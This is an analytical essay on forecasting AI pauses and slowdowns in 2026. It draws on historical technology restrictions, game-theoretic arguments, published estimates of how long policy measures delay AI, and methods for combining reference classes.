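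No press in Istanbul printed books in Ottoman Turkish until 1729. People sometimes cite this delay as evidence that an Ottoman ban on printing worked, but there may have been no ban. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story that two sultans outlawed printing to a rumour that began in early modern Europe.

Britain's controls on machinery lasted much longer than the phrase "failed restriction" suggests. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the export of machines or the emigration of artisans. According to Juhász and Steinwender (2023), in *Industrial Policy and the Great Divergence*, the ban on skilled workers leaving ended in 1825 and the ban on exporting machinery ended in 1843.

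Rosenbloom (2025), in *The Industrial Revolution in the United States*, calls the efforts to keep cotton-spinning technology in Britain largely futile. James Watt's steam engine was first used on the Continent about 3 years after its introduction in Britain. The lag was about 4 years for the spinning jenny, 10 for the water frame and 20 for the mule, which combined features of the jenny and the water frame. The jenny reached the Continent in 1772, two years before Parliament banned the export of tools for making cotton.

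The mule's twenty-year delay may not mean that the law partly succeeded, because technologies often spread slowly even when nobody is trying to stop them. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates that countries took an average of 42 years to adopt a new technology. That average includes poor and distant countries, so France should have been quicker. But the twenty years also included a revolution in France and a war with Britain, and nobody has separated their effects from those of the law.

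Enforcement was weak. In 1787 customs officers foiled a plan by the American Tench Coxe to get designs for the water frame out of Britain, but within a year Coxe had models by another route. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found that the rules became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, smugglers could buy insurance against discovery.

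Yet even after the machines arrived, the United States had only about 2,000 cotton spindles in 1800, while Britain had 3.3 million. Rosenbloom attributes the British advantage to larger scale and cheaper labour and capital. American mills multiplied only after Congress banned trade with Britain in 1807, which kept out British cloth. Britain therefore kept its lead for decades despite losing its secrets, mostly for reasons unrelated to export controls.

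Whether encryption controls seem to have collapsed quickly depends on the starting date. The United States had treated encryption as a munition since the Cold War and lifted most of the export limits in 2000, so the five-year collapse that Barnett and colleagues describe covers only the last part of that history. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for which it would hold a spare key, but hardly anyone bought it.

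The policy did affect people who used whatever software they were given. For much of the 1990s, American companies sold foreign customers web browsers with 40-bit keys, which have only about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break one of these keys. The controls did not stop anyone determined to get strong encryption, but they kept many ordinary users from having it for several years.

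### Preventing an invention and containing copies

In all three cases the authorities were trying to contain something that already existed. Jeffrey Heninger, who has done research for AI Impacts, argues that preventing innovation is much easier than stopping a technology from spreading. Most of an industry's innovation happens in a few cities, which need investors, skilled people and a chance to profit legally. If regulation breaks up such a cluster, it seldom forms again elsewhere. An imitator needs much less, because the design already exists and its benefits are clear. By Heninger's count, only the United States and France developed nuclear weapons independently.

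If Heninger is right, the smuggled machines and the spread of PGP are poor guides to a ban on systems that nobody has built. The reinvention of public-key encryption, like the wartime research on chain reactions, is no test of a ban either. Public-key encryption lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. A mathematician at a British intelligence agency worked out a practical form of it in 1973. American academics had invented it again by 1977 even though the agency kept it secret, but they were free to work on the problem and publish the answer.

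Copying was not always easy, either. A spinning mule reached Philadelphia in 1783, but the mechanic who tried to assemble it failed. In 1824 British engineers and manufacturers disagreed before Parliament about what the French would need to copy a textile machine. The London engineer Henry Maudslay thought drawings were enough, while manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow said the French would need a full-size example. The millwright William Fairbairn said the French already had English machines and "have failed in setting them to work". Jeremy concludes that in the early stages a machine was of little use without a mechanic who understood it.

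An AI model is far easier to copy. Some developers release open-weight models by publishing the billions of numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable computers can then run or modify the model. Aguirre points out that further training can remove any safety measures. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many tests of reasoning, four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. The best open-weight models are still only months behind the leading closed ones, whereas British textile machines took between 4 and 20 years to reach the Continent.

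The best precedent for AI therefore depends on whether the capability already exists. For anything a published model can already do, encryption is the closest match, and the prospects for control are poor. Heninger's argument applies to systems more capable than any that exist, but it is weaker because the leading developers are not all in one country. Chinese companies are close behind American ones, so regulation that broke up the San Francisco cluster would still leave a Chinese one operating.

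### Rivals, equipment and verification

A large, quick advantage should make restraint harder, because whoever holds back soon falls behind. But a large advantage can also spread slowly. Mechanical spinning transformed Britain, yet in the 1880s, a century after the first machines crossed the Atlantic, the United States still had only about a third as many spindles as Britain. AI can spread faster because it is delivered over the internet, although companies still have to reorganise their work around it. A forecaster should therefore rate the size and speed of the advantage separately.

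Military rivalry is usually a reason to expect less restraint, since each government fears what the other will do with the technology. It also gives governments a motive to restrain each other, as when other countries pressed Ukraine to give up the Soviet warheads it had inherited. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China while encouraging its own companies to build faster. Rivalry therefore makes the leading countries less likely to stop, but it may increase the chance that they force other countries to.

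Having few capable actors should make restraint easier, because fewer governments or companies have to agree and each can watch the others. Perhaps a dozen companies can train a model near the frontier, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese. That may favour an AI agreement, but small numbers don't guarantee restraint, since two governments were enough for the nuclear arms race.

There are few actors partly because the equipment is scarce. Aguirre compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, since both are expensive, hard to produce and countable. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of those chips. A leading chip of 2023 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that speed, the 10^25 operations used to train GPT-4 would take one chip about 800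 years, or 10,000 chips about a month.

The comparison with uranium weakens over time. The amount of uranium in a bomb has a physical lower limit, but better methods keep reducing the computation that a given capability requires. If the requirement halved every year, then after five years about 300 chips could do the same work in a month. Aguirre also notes that developers need much less computation if they start from an existing model. Scarce equipment is therefore a good reason to expect that a restriction on the largest systems could be enforced for some years, but a much weaker reason to expect it to last for decades.

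Governments also have to want to use this advantage. American prosecutors have brought several cases against people accused of smuggling AI chips to China, so the controls leak, as Britain's did. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. The main obstacle to controlling chips may therefore be the money a government gives up by doing so. The Manchester manufacturers, by contrast, wanted to keep their machines from foreigners.

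Restraint should also last longer if each side can check on the other. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. A large data centre is much easier to find than a laboratory because it uses as much electricity as a town. But nobody can tell from outside whether its chips are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the hardware or its records. Limits on AI would therefore be easier to verify than a ban on biological weapons, but probably harder than a ban on nuclear tests, which seismometers can detect from another continent.

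### Profits and public opposition

In his 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas named three features that had helped single actors hold back: the technology took a long time to build and had an uncertain payoff, with nothing profitable to sell along the way; a single institution controlled the work; and the public disliked the idea. Maas thought AI had these features weakly or not at all, and that it also lacked many of the features that had made joint weapons bans possible.

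AI companies' sales are now much stronger evidence for Maas's view than they were in 2022. The companies sell tens of billions of dollars of services a year, and revenue from each model helps fund the next. A nuclear-powered aircraft could earn nothing until it flew, so its sponsors could cancel it without upsetting any customers. However, some leading AI companies still spend much more than they earn and depend on investors, who could lose confidence for reasons unrelated to safety.

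No single institution controls advanced AI either. Several companies compete at the frontier, and no government could cancel AI by refusing to fund it, as the Soviet authorities did with their early internet. Maas mentions that institutions can also delay a technology by backing a rival approach. AI based on neural networks may have arrived decades late because early funding and attention went to programming computers with explicit rules. Maas suggests that governments might delay advanced AI by steering investment towards different hardware. That would be much harder now than in 1990, because the chip industry has organised itself around neural networks.

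Public opposition has changed most in the other direction. In 2025 half of American adults told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Residents in many American towns have blocked or delayed data centres, as protesters once did with nuclear plants. But this worry is weaker than the aversion that helped to stop human cloning, because hundreds of millions of people use AI every week, while few people had a use for human cloning. Local objections to noise and electricity bills may also move a data centre to another town without slowing AI.

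### Technologies that would ruin their maker

Grace argues that a machine that would ruin its maker is no more tempting than a worthless one. If so, forecasters may be putting AI in the wrong reference class. Grace uses a two-player game to show how much the decision to build depends on the danger. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. Building also has a chance *p* of destroying everything, in which case each player loses 10.

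If the other player holds back, the expected gain from building is

10(1 − p) − 10p − 1 = 9 − 20p

which is positive only if *p* is below 45 per cent. If the other player builds, building as well gives −1 − 10p, while holding back gives −10, so it is better to build unless *p* is above 90 per cent. Below 45 per cent the game is an ordinary arms race. Above 90 per cent nobody should build, whatever the other does. In between, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other could both hold back.

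These thresholds depend heavily on the invented payoffs. Most people would consider extinction much worse than losing to a rival. If extinction is scored as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, a player should start building alone only if *p* is below about 8 per cent, but should follow a rival who builds if *p* is anywhere up to 90 per cent. The 90 per cent threshold is so high because two builders in the game are no more dangerous than one. If each project had a separate chance *p* of causing extinction, following a rival would make sense only if *p* were below about 9 per cent.

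Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, which is close to both lower thresholds. The game is too crude to settle whether AI companies are in an arms race, but it does show that it matters a great deal whether a second project adds danger of its own or only shares a danger that already exists. People who think the first system built will decide everything tend to see little extra harm in joining the race.

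So far, belief in the danger has not been enough to stop developers. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a 2023 statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, and all three companies have kept building more capable models. Their leaders may think the risk is small enough to accept, or that a rival would build anyway. Either way, Grace's argument applies only to developers who believe their own next system would probably ruin them.

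The profits that Maas describes make that belief harder to reach, because developers never face a single decision to build the ruinous machine. If advanced AI is ten steps away and each step has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 18 per cent. That might deter a company that had to accept it all at once, but a company that takes one profitable step at a time accepts only 2 per cent at each step. Grace's comparison with worthless machines holds only if the danger is visible before the last profitable step.

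The table compares AI with four earlier technologies on these features. It includes ease of copying because that matters for how technologies spread. The entries are judgements, and several would have been different ten years earlier.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Strong encryption, 1990s | Human cloning | Solar geoengineering | Advanced AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes | No | No | Some | No | Depends on the rule |
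| Quick, large advantage for the first user | Yes | Small | No | No | Probably |
| Military rivalry | Strong | Some | None | Little | Strong |
| Few capable actors | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes, at the frontier |
| Scarce equipment | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes, but less each year |
| Easy to verify | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Profitable intermediate products | Few | Yes | Some | No | Yes |
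| Strong public opposition | Some | No | Yes | Yes | Growing |
| Ruinous to the developer | Through retaliation | No | No | Unlikely | Disputed |
| Cheap to copy | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, once the weights are public |

Nuclear weapons are the closest match for a restriction on new frontier systems, because both involve rivalry, few actors and scarce equipment. But AI already has millions of paying customers, which makes it harder to restrict than nuclear weapons were. A forecaster who starts from the nuclear record should therefore expect less restraint for AI, unless developers come to believe that the next system would destroy them too.

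## Forecasting an AI pause or slowdown

"Less restraint than for nuclear weapons" is too vague a forecast for anyone to say later whether it came true, and "an AI pause" is hardly better. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) In the same essay he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A forecast of an AI pause in 2026 could therefore be judged either right or wrong, depending on what counts as a pause.

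A pause is a halt to a defined kind of development, for a set time or until a condition is met. Anthropic's delay is a pause if the defined kind is "pretraining Anthropic's next model", but not if it is "AI research at Anthropic", which continued. A slowdown lowers the rate of development without halting it. In 2026, most people in the industry used the word "pacing", which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Because this defines pacing by its effect, telling whether it has happened requires estimating when those AIs would otherwise have arrived. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains of pacing that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

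### Writing a question that can be resolved

A usable forecasting question about an AI pause specifies the actors, the activity they would stop, the minimum length of the pause and the date by which it must begin. It also needs a source of evidence that both sides of a bet would accept.

The activity to be paused is the hardest part to define. *AI breakout time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, lists several options. An agreement could hold each company at its present level, let laggards catch up with the leader, forbid a particular dangerous capability, or cap the number of AI chips that anyone may own. If laggards may catch up, every company except the leader could keep improving its models during the pause.

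Even a modest rule requires several choices about timing. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) considers requiring companies to wait before using a new model for their own work. The wait could last a fixed number of days or until the model meets some condition, and it could begin at the model's first saved version or its last. The post settles on a number of calendar days, counted from when the developer files a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights) with an auditor. An outsider could check that date without knowing the company's intentions.

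A company's stated intentions are a poor basis for deciding whether a forecast of a pause came true. On LessWrong, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that somebody inside the company would expose a fake pause. Neither can be sure, and most forecasts will have to rely on public statements until outsiders can see how companies use their chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report this regularly and that auditors check the reports. Without such checks, Lifland argues, a company could do forbidden work on computers that nobody monitors.

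Three very different events might each make the headline "AI pause". The lengths and the date below are illustrative.

| | One company's delay | National moratorium | Verified international halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind | The US federal government | The United States and China |
| Activity | Starting a planned frontier training run | All training runs above a stated amount of computation | The same runs, in both countries |
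| Minimum length | 30 days | 180 days | 365 days |
| Must begin during | 2027 or 2028 | 2027 or 2028 | 2027 or 2028 |
| Evidence | A public statement by the company | The text of a law or binding order | A published agreement and inspection reports |

Anthropic has already done roughly what the first column describes, without needing anyone's permission. A moratorium requires a government willing to stop some of its country's most valuable companies. The halt requires two rival governments to agree, and a way for each to check on the other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose such an agreement, which would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while letting people keep using current AI applications. They accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

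The columns also constrain one another. If the United States carried out its side of the halt by law, the halt would also count as a national moratorium, since 365 days is longer than 180. It would therefore be a mistake to give the moratorium a 5 per cent chance and the halt 8 per cent.

Some plausible pauses fall between the columns. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which one company stops its frontier training, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and starts again if its rivals do not follow. Such a pause might last two months and still achieve its purpose of finding out whether anyone would join. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) described an older scheme, in which a developer stops when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, tells other developers so that they stop too, and resumes once it meets certain safety thresholds.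 Test results are easier to judge than rivals' reactions, and Irving admits that companies seldom act on evidence as ambiguous as those reactions.

Forecasters should not rely too heavily on written promises to pause. Anthropic once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Nine months later it delayed a training run without any such trigger.

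### Start, duration and effect

People who ask "how likely is a pause?" often want to know three things: the chance that one starts, how long it lasts once it has begun, and how much later the feared capability arrives as a result. The average delay to the capability combines all three:

average delay = chance of a start × average length × share of that length that becomes delay

Suppose a pause has a 10 per cent chance of starting, would last 12 months on average, and would cause a delay half as long as the pause. The average delay is then 0.6 months. This is a strange number to plan around, since there is a 90 per cent chance of no delay and a 10 per cent chance of one that probably lasts months.

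The formula also fails if long pauses delay the capability by a larger share of their length than short ones do, as is probably the case. Suppose half of all pauses last 2 months and delay the capability by a tenth of that time, while the other half last 22 months and delay it by nine-tenths of that time. The average length is still 12 months and the average share is still a half, so the formula gives a delay of 6 months, but the actual average is 10. It is safer to estimate the delays from short and long pauses separately.

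Historical lists of technology restrictions are mainly evidence of how long restrictions last. They are weaker evidence of how likely a restriction is, because they leave out those that people considered but never imposed. They are also weaker evidence of how much restrictions delay a technology, because they seldom estimate when it would otherwise have arrived.

The restrictions in the survival calculations above are a loose guide even to how long an AI pause would last. They ended at a rate of about 1 to 2 per cent a year, which would give a new moratorium a 98 or 99 per cent chance of lasting a year. That is surely too high for AI. Those nine cases are famous partly because they lasted, and few of them restricted anything that companies were as eager to sell as AI. The recombinant DNA moratorium is a better match for a pause by AI developers because the researchers imposed it on themselves,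 and it lasted seven months for most of the work.

A pause imposed by law may last longer than one a company chooses. Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that temporary bans tend to become permanent, because the coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence. This argument does not apply to a company that delays its own training run, since the executives who ordered the delay can end or extend it. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend its delay if its safety and security work has not gone well enough by January.

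How long a national moratorium could last depends partly on foreign rivals. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks this is the wrong measure, because the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China and will increasingly be able to use it to speed up research. If Parrack is right, an American government could sustain a moratorium for longer than the lead in models suggests. But the advantage in computing power is unlikely to reassure legislators if they see a Chinese model overtake the best American one.

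### Why six weeks may become two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That is 5 to 7 per cent of the length of the delay.

The figure comes from a simulation of how fast AI improves once AI systems do much of the research on their successors. The forecasters add a policy to the simulation and measure how much it delays a given milestone. Because they are very unsure of the inputs, they report the median of a wide distribution. The result for Anthropic is small because the company postponed one pretraining run but did not stop its research. Its staff can spend the six weeks testing ideas on smaller models, so the run that starts in January should be better than the one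 they would have started in November. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay to the milestone.

The simulated delay also leaves out Anthropic's transfer of staff. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. If they stay there, the transfer could slow its research for much longer than six weeks.

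Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the forecasters' estimate of 2 to 3 days, which concerns the date of a capability rather than Anthropic's position in the race. The race also limits how far a pause by one company can push back that date. If Anthropic were three weeks ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival kept going, even a complete six-week stop could not delay the world's first model of a given strength by more than three weeks.

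Rules that apply to every new model have a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and says Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The table compares published estimates for several measures. The estimates vary partly because they use different milestones.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
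|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI automates all AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
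| 60–90-day wait for each new model | AI automates all AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 15 per cent cap on computing power for capabilities research | Runaway improvement of AI by AI | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The same 14-day wait delays later milestones more because it applies to more generations of models, but the total delay is less than the sum of the waits. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who finds Amodei's offer hopelessly inadequate, assumes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that six more generations would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026)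 estimate that a 14-day wait would cause less than half that delay, because researchers would keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse.

The cap on computing power has the largest estimated effect because it restricts research directly. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company spends 64 per cent of its computing power on capabilities research, so a 15 per cent cap would cut that share by about three-quarters. Larsen and Dean call their one-year estimate rough and assume that the cap starts in January 2027.

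Lifland and Gould and Bostock get similar results, but this is weak confirmation because both used the AI Futures Project's model. If the model overestimates how quickly AI research speeds up, all their figures will be wrong. Nobody can check the figures afterwards in the usual way either, because nobody will observe what would have happened if Anthropic had started training in November.

### Catch-up growth after a pause

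A larger pause might also delay AI by less time than the pause lasts. If chips keep improving while training is forbidden, developers could use much more computing power when the ban ends and return quickly to the old trend. This is catch-up growth, and AI researchers call the stored-up potential behind it a hardware overhang. If AI caught up completely, even a five-year pause would cause no long-run delay. Progress would also come in a burst, which could be more dangerous than steady growth because safety researchers would have less time with each new generation of models.

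Heninger looked for the same pattern in other technologies. To count, a technology had to show a clear trend, then a pause caused by something external, such as a war or a law, then growth fast enough to return it to the trend because an important input had improved during the pause. He found no good example in 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, which together contained several hundred graphs, or among technologies that governments had banned and then fully legalised.

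The closest precedent was the land speed record. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, when the war diverted industry to other things, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once a car had one, the record rose very quickly for two years. But it never quite reached the pre-war trend, and then stalled again. Optical cables better match the expected pattern of a pause followed by a rapid return to trend, but that pause had an internal cause, because the next generation of cables needed three design changes to work together.

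American Prohibition (1920 to 1933) should have been a good test, because industrial methods improved while brewing and distilling were illegal and other countries kept producing alcohol, but Heninger could not find comparable data on production costs. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which at least does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

He also notes that advocates of lighter nuclear regulation hope to make reactors about ten times cheaper to build. If costs could catch up to where the 1960s trend would have taken them, reactors should become about a million times cheaper, which nobody expects. The example is weak evidence, because the trend covers only 1963 to 1966 and could hardly have continued for sixty years.

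Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban. He searched widely, but few of the graphs he examined can have contained a pause that had an outside cause and later ended completely, and the others could not test whether progress catches up after such a pause. If there were five such pauses (he gives no count) and none led to full catch-up, the true rate of full catch-up could still be as high as 45 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The land speed record is also an odd precedent for AI, since hardly anyone had a financial stake in it.

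His explanations for the finding may be more useful than the finding itself. Governments rarely lift bans completely. A ban also discourages investors and students, who may not come back. And a pause in AI would slow the improvement of AI chips by reducing demand for them, whereas racing cars made no difference to the market for jet engines.

These explanations fit a long national moratorium much better than Anthropic's six-week delay, which gives investors no reason to abandon AI and will barely affect chip makers. The estimate of 2 to 3 days implies that Anthropic will recover nearly all the lost time. This is consistent with Heninger's results because only one stage of one company's work stopped. Forecasters should therefore expect strong catch-up after short, narrow pauses and much less after long, broad ones.

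If Heninger is right about investors, a pause could delay AI by more than its own length. The forum user wolajacy (2026) fears this in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that recent progress depends on rapid growth in investment that would be very hard to restart, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter". Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of a stop lasting an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. A two-year pause followed by an eight-year slump would fit both views. Such a slump seems less likely than it would have been five years ago, because AI companies could still sell the models they have. But their plans for new data centres depend on investors who expect much better models.

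### Combining several reference classes

For the chance that a pause starts, a forecaster has to combine reference classes that point in different directions. Take the national moratorium in the table of questions, and suppose there are three defensible classes. Governments halted 2 per cent of technologies that were already making large profits, 10 per cent of those that experts thought could kill millions of people, and 25 per cent of those whose own developers had asked for limits. (All three rates are invented.) The forecaster gives the classes weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, according to how closely each seems to resemble AI:

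0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 25% = 1% + 3% + 5% = 9%

More than half of the result comes from the class with the smallest weight, so the forecaster should check the 25 per cent figure especially carefully. It probably rests on only a few cases. Other forecasters might choose different weights.

| Weights on the 2%, 10% and 25% classes | Forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 5.9% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 9.0% |
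| One-third each | 12.3% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 15.9% |

Any weighting of these reference classes gives a forecast between 2 and 25 per cent. A forecaster who gives 60 per cent after consulting them must be relying on something else and should say what it is.

All the rates must also cover the same period. If the 25 per cent is the share halted within ten years, but the question covers only two, the two-year figure is about 5.6 per cent, assuming a constant hazard. Using that figure lowers the forecast from 9 to about 5 per cent, a bigger change than would result from settling many of the disagreements about the weights.

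The method of averaging also affects the forecast. A plain average is appropriate if one of the classes is the right guide and the forecaster does not know which. Some forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which treats each class as a separate, imperfect estimate of the same probability. With the original weights, this gives 5.6 per cent instead of 9. Neither method is always right, but choosing between them after seeing the results also lets forecasters pick the answer they wanted.

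### Adjusting for the events of 2026

Historical rates do not reflect recent events, and several events in 2026 were relevant to the chance of a pause or slowdown. In June, Anthropic warned that AI might be able to build its own successors within two years, and called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development.

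Amodei followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported the essay, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it more cautiously, and the Trump White House pushed back. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that companies could game the measure.

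To include such evidence, a forecaster can convert the probability into odds and multiply by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence would be if a moratorium were coming than if it were not. A forecast of 9 per cent means odds of 9 to 91. If the year's calls for restraint were three times as likely with a moratorium coming as without one, the odds become 27 to 91, or about 23 per cent.

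A forecaster can easily update too much on this kind of evidence. Suppose the forecaster instead treats the June report, the July letter, the September essay and Anthropic's delay as four separate pieces of evidence, each with a modest ratio of 2. Together they multiply the odds by 16, and the forecast rises to 61 per cent. But the four are closely related, because Anthropic was responsible for three of them and all four reflect the same alarm inside AI companies about systems that improve themselves. The November delay is much less surprising given the September essay, so its ratio should be much closer to 1.

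A subtler form of double counting happens in the weights. If the forecaster gave a weight of 0.2 to technologies whose developers had asked for limits, presumably because AI developers have asked for limits, then multiplying the odds because of those requests counts them twice. One remedy is to set the weights using only what people knew on a fixed date, such as the end of 2025, and to use later events only in the adjustment.

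The adjustment must also include evidence against a moratorium. The White House opposed the September essay, and the man who wrote it still rejects a pause. If this evidence is half as likely when a moratorium is coming as when one is not, it reduces the ratio from 3 to 1.5. The forecast is then 13 per cent, or between 9 and 22 per cent across the weights in the table. These ratios are invented too, but writing them down lets a critic dispute a particular number.

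Diplomacy in 2026 was more relevant to the international halt. In September, the White House and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded the agreement in a November essay. He also wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Keeping them would leave American negotiators less to offer in return for a halt.

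A hotline between governments makes a halt in AI training slightly more likely, because governments that can already exchange warnings have less left to negotiate. But a hotline does not itself prevent training, and governments also set up hotlines when they have no intention of disarming. The United States and the Soviet Union opened one in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades.

Published forecasts are of limited help in estimating how likely a pause or slowdown is to begin. Leicht predicts that "we *will* try to pace at some point in the near future" but gives neither a date nor a probability. Lifland and others assume a policy is in place and estimate its effects. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes how action by the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but the project says this is a recommendation, not a prediction.

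The usefulness of a pause forecast also depends on how fast AI is expected to progress. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. If a moratorium has a 5 per cent chance of starting each year, the chance that one starts within three years is 14 per cent. If Christiano is right, however, the relevant figure is the 5 per cent chance for the next year. Alarm about short timelines could raise that chance, but governments would have much less time to act.

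### A checklist for judging someone else's forecast

- Look for the actors, the activity, the minimum length and the deadline. If any is missing, ask the forecaster whether Anthropic's six-week delay would have counted.
- Check who would decide the answer and what they would be able to see. A question about secret training runs may never get one.
- Find out whether the number is a chance that a pause starts, a length, or a delay to a capability. A 10 per cent chance of a two-year pause is often misquoted as a 10 per cent chance of a two-year delay.
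- Ask for the reference classes, including any that the forecaster rejected, and for the date on which they chose them. The excluded cases often matter more than the weights.
- See whether every rate covers the same period as the question.
- Change the weights within reason. If the forecast goes from 6 to 16 per cent, a forecaster who reports only "9 per cent" is hiding most of the uncertainty.
- List the recent events behind any adjustment and cross out those that merely repeat another or that already influenced the choice of classes.
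- For a claimed effect, check what continues during the pause. Research, chip production and rivals can each recover much of the lost time.
- If several forecasts agree, check whether they come from the same model.
- Ask what would change the forecaster's mind within a year. For a forecast made in December 2026, one early test is whether Anthropic starts its training run in January.
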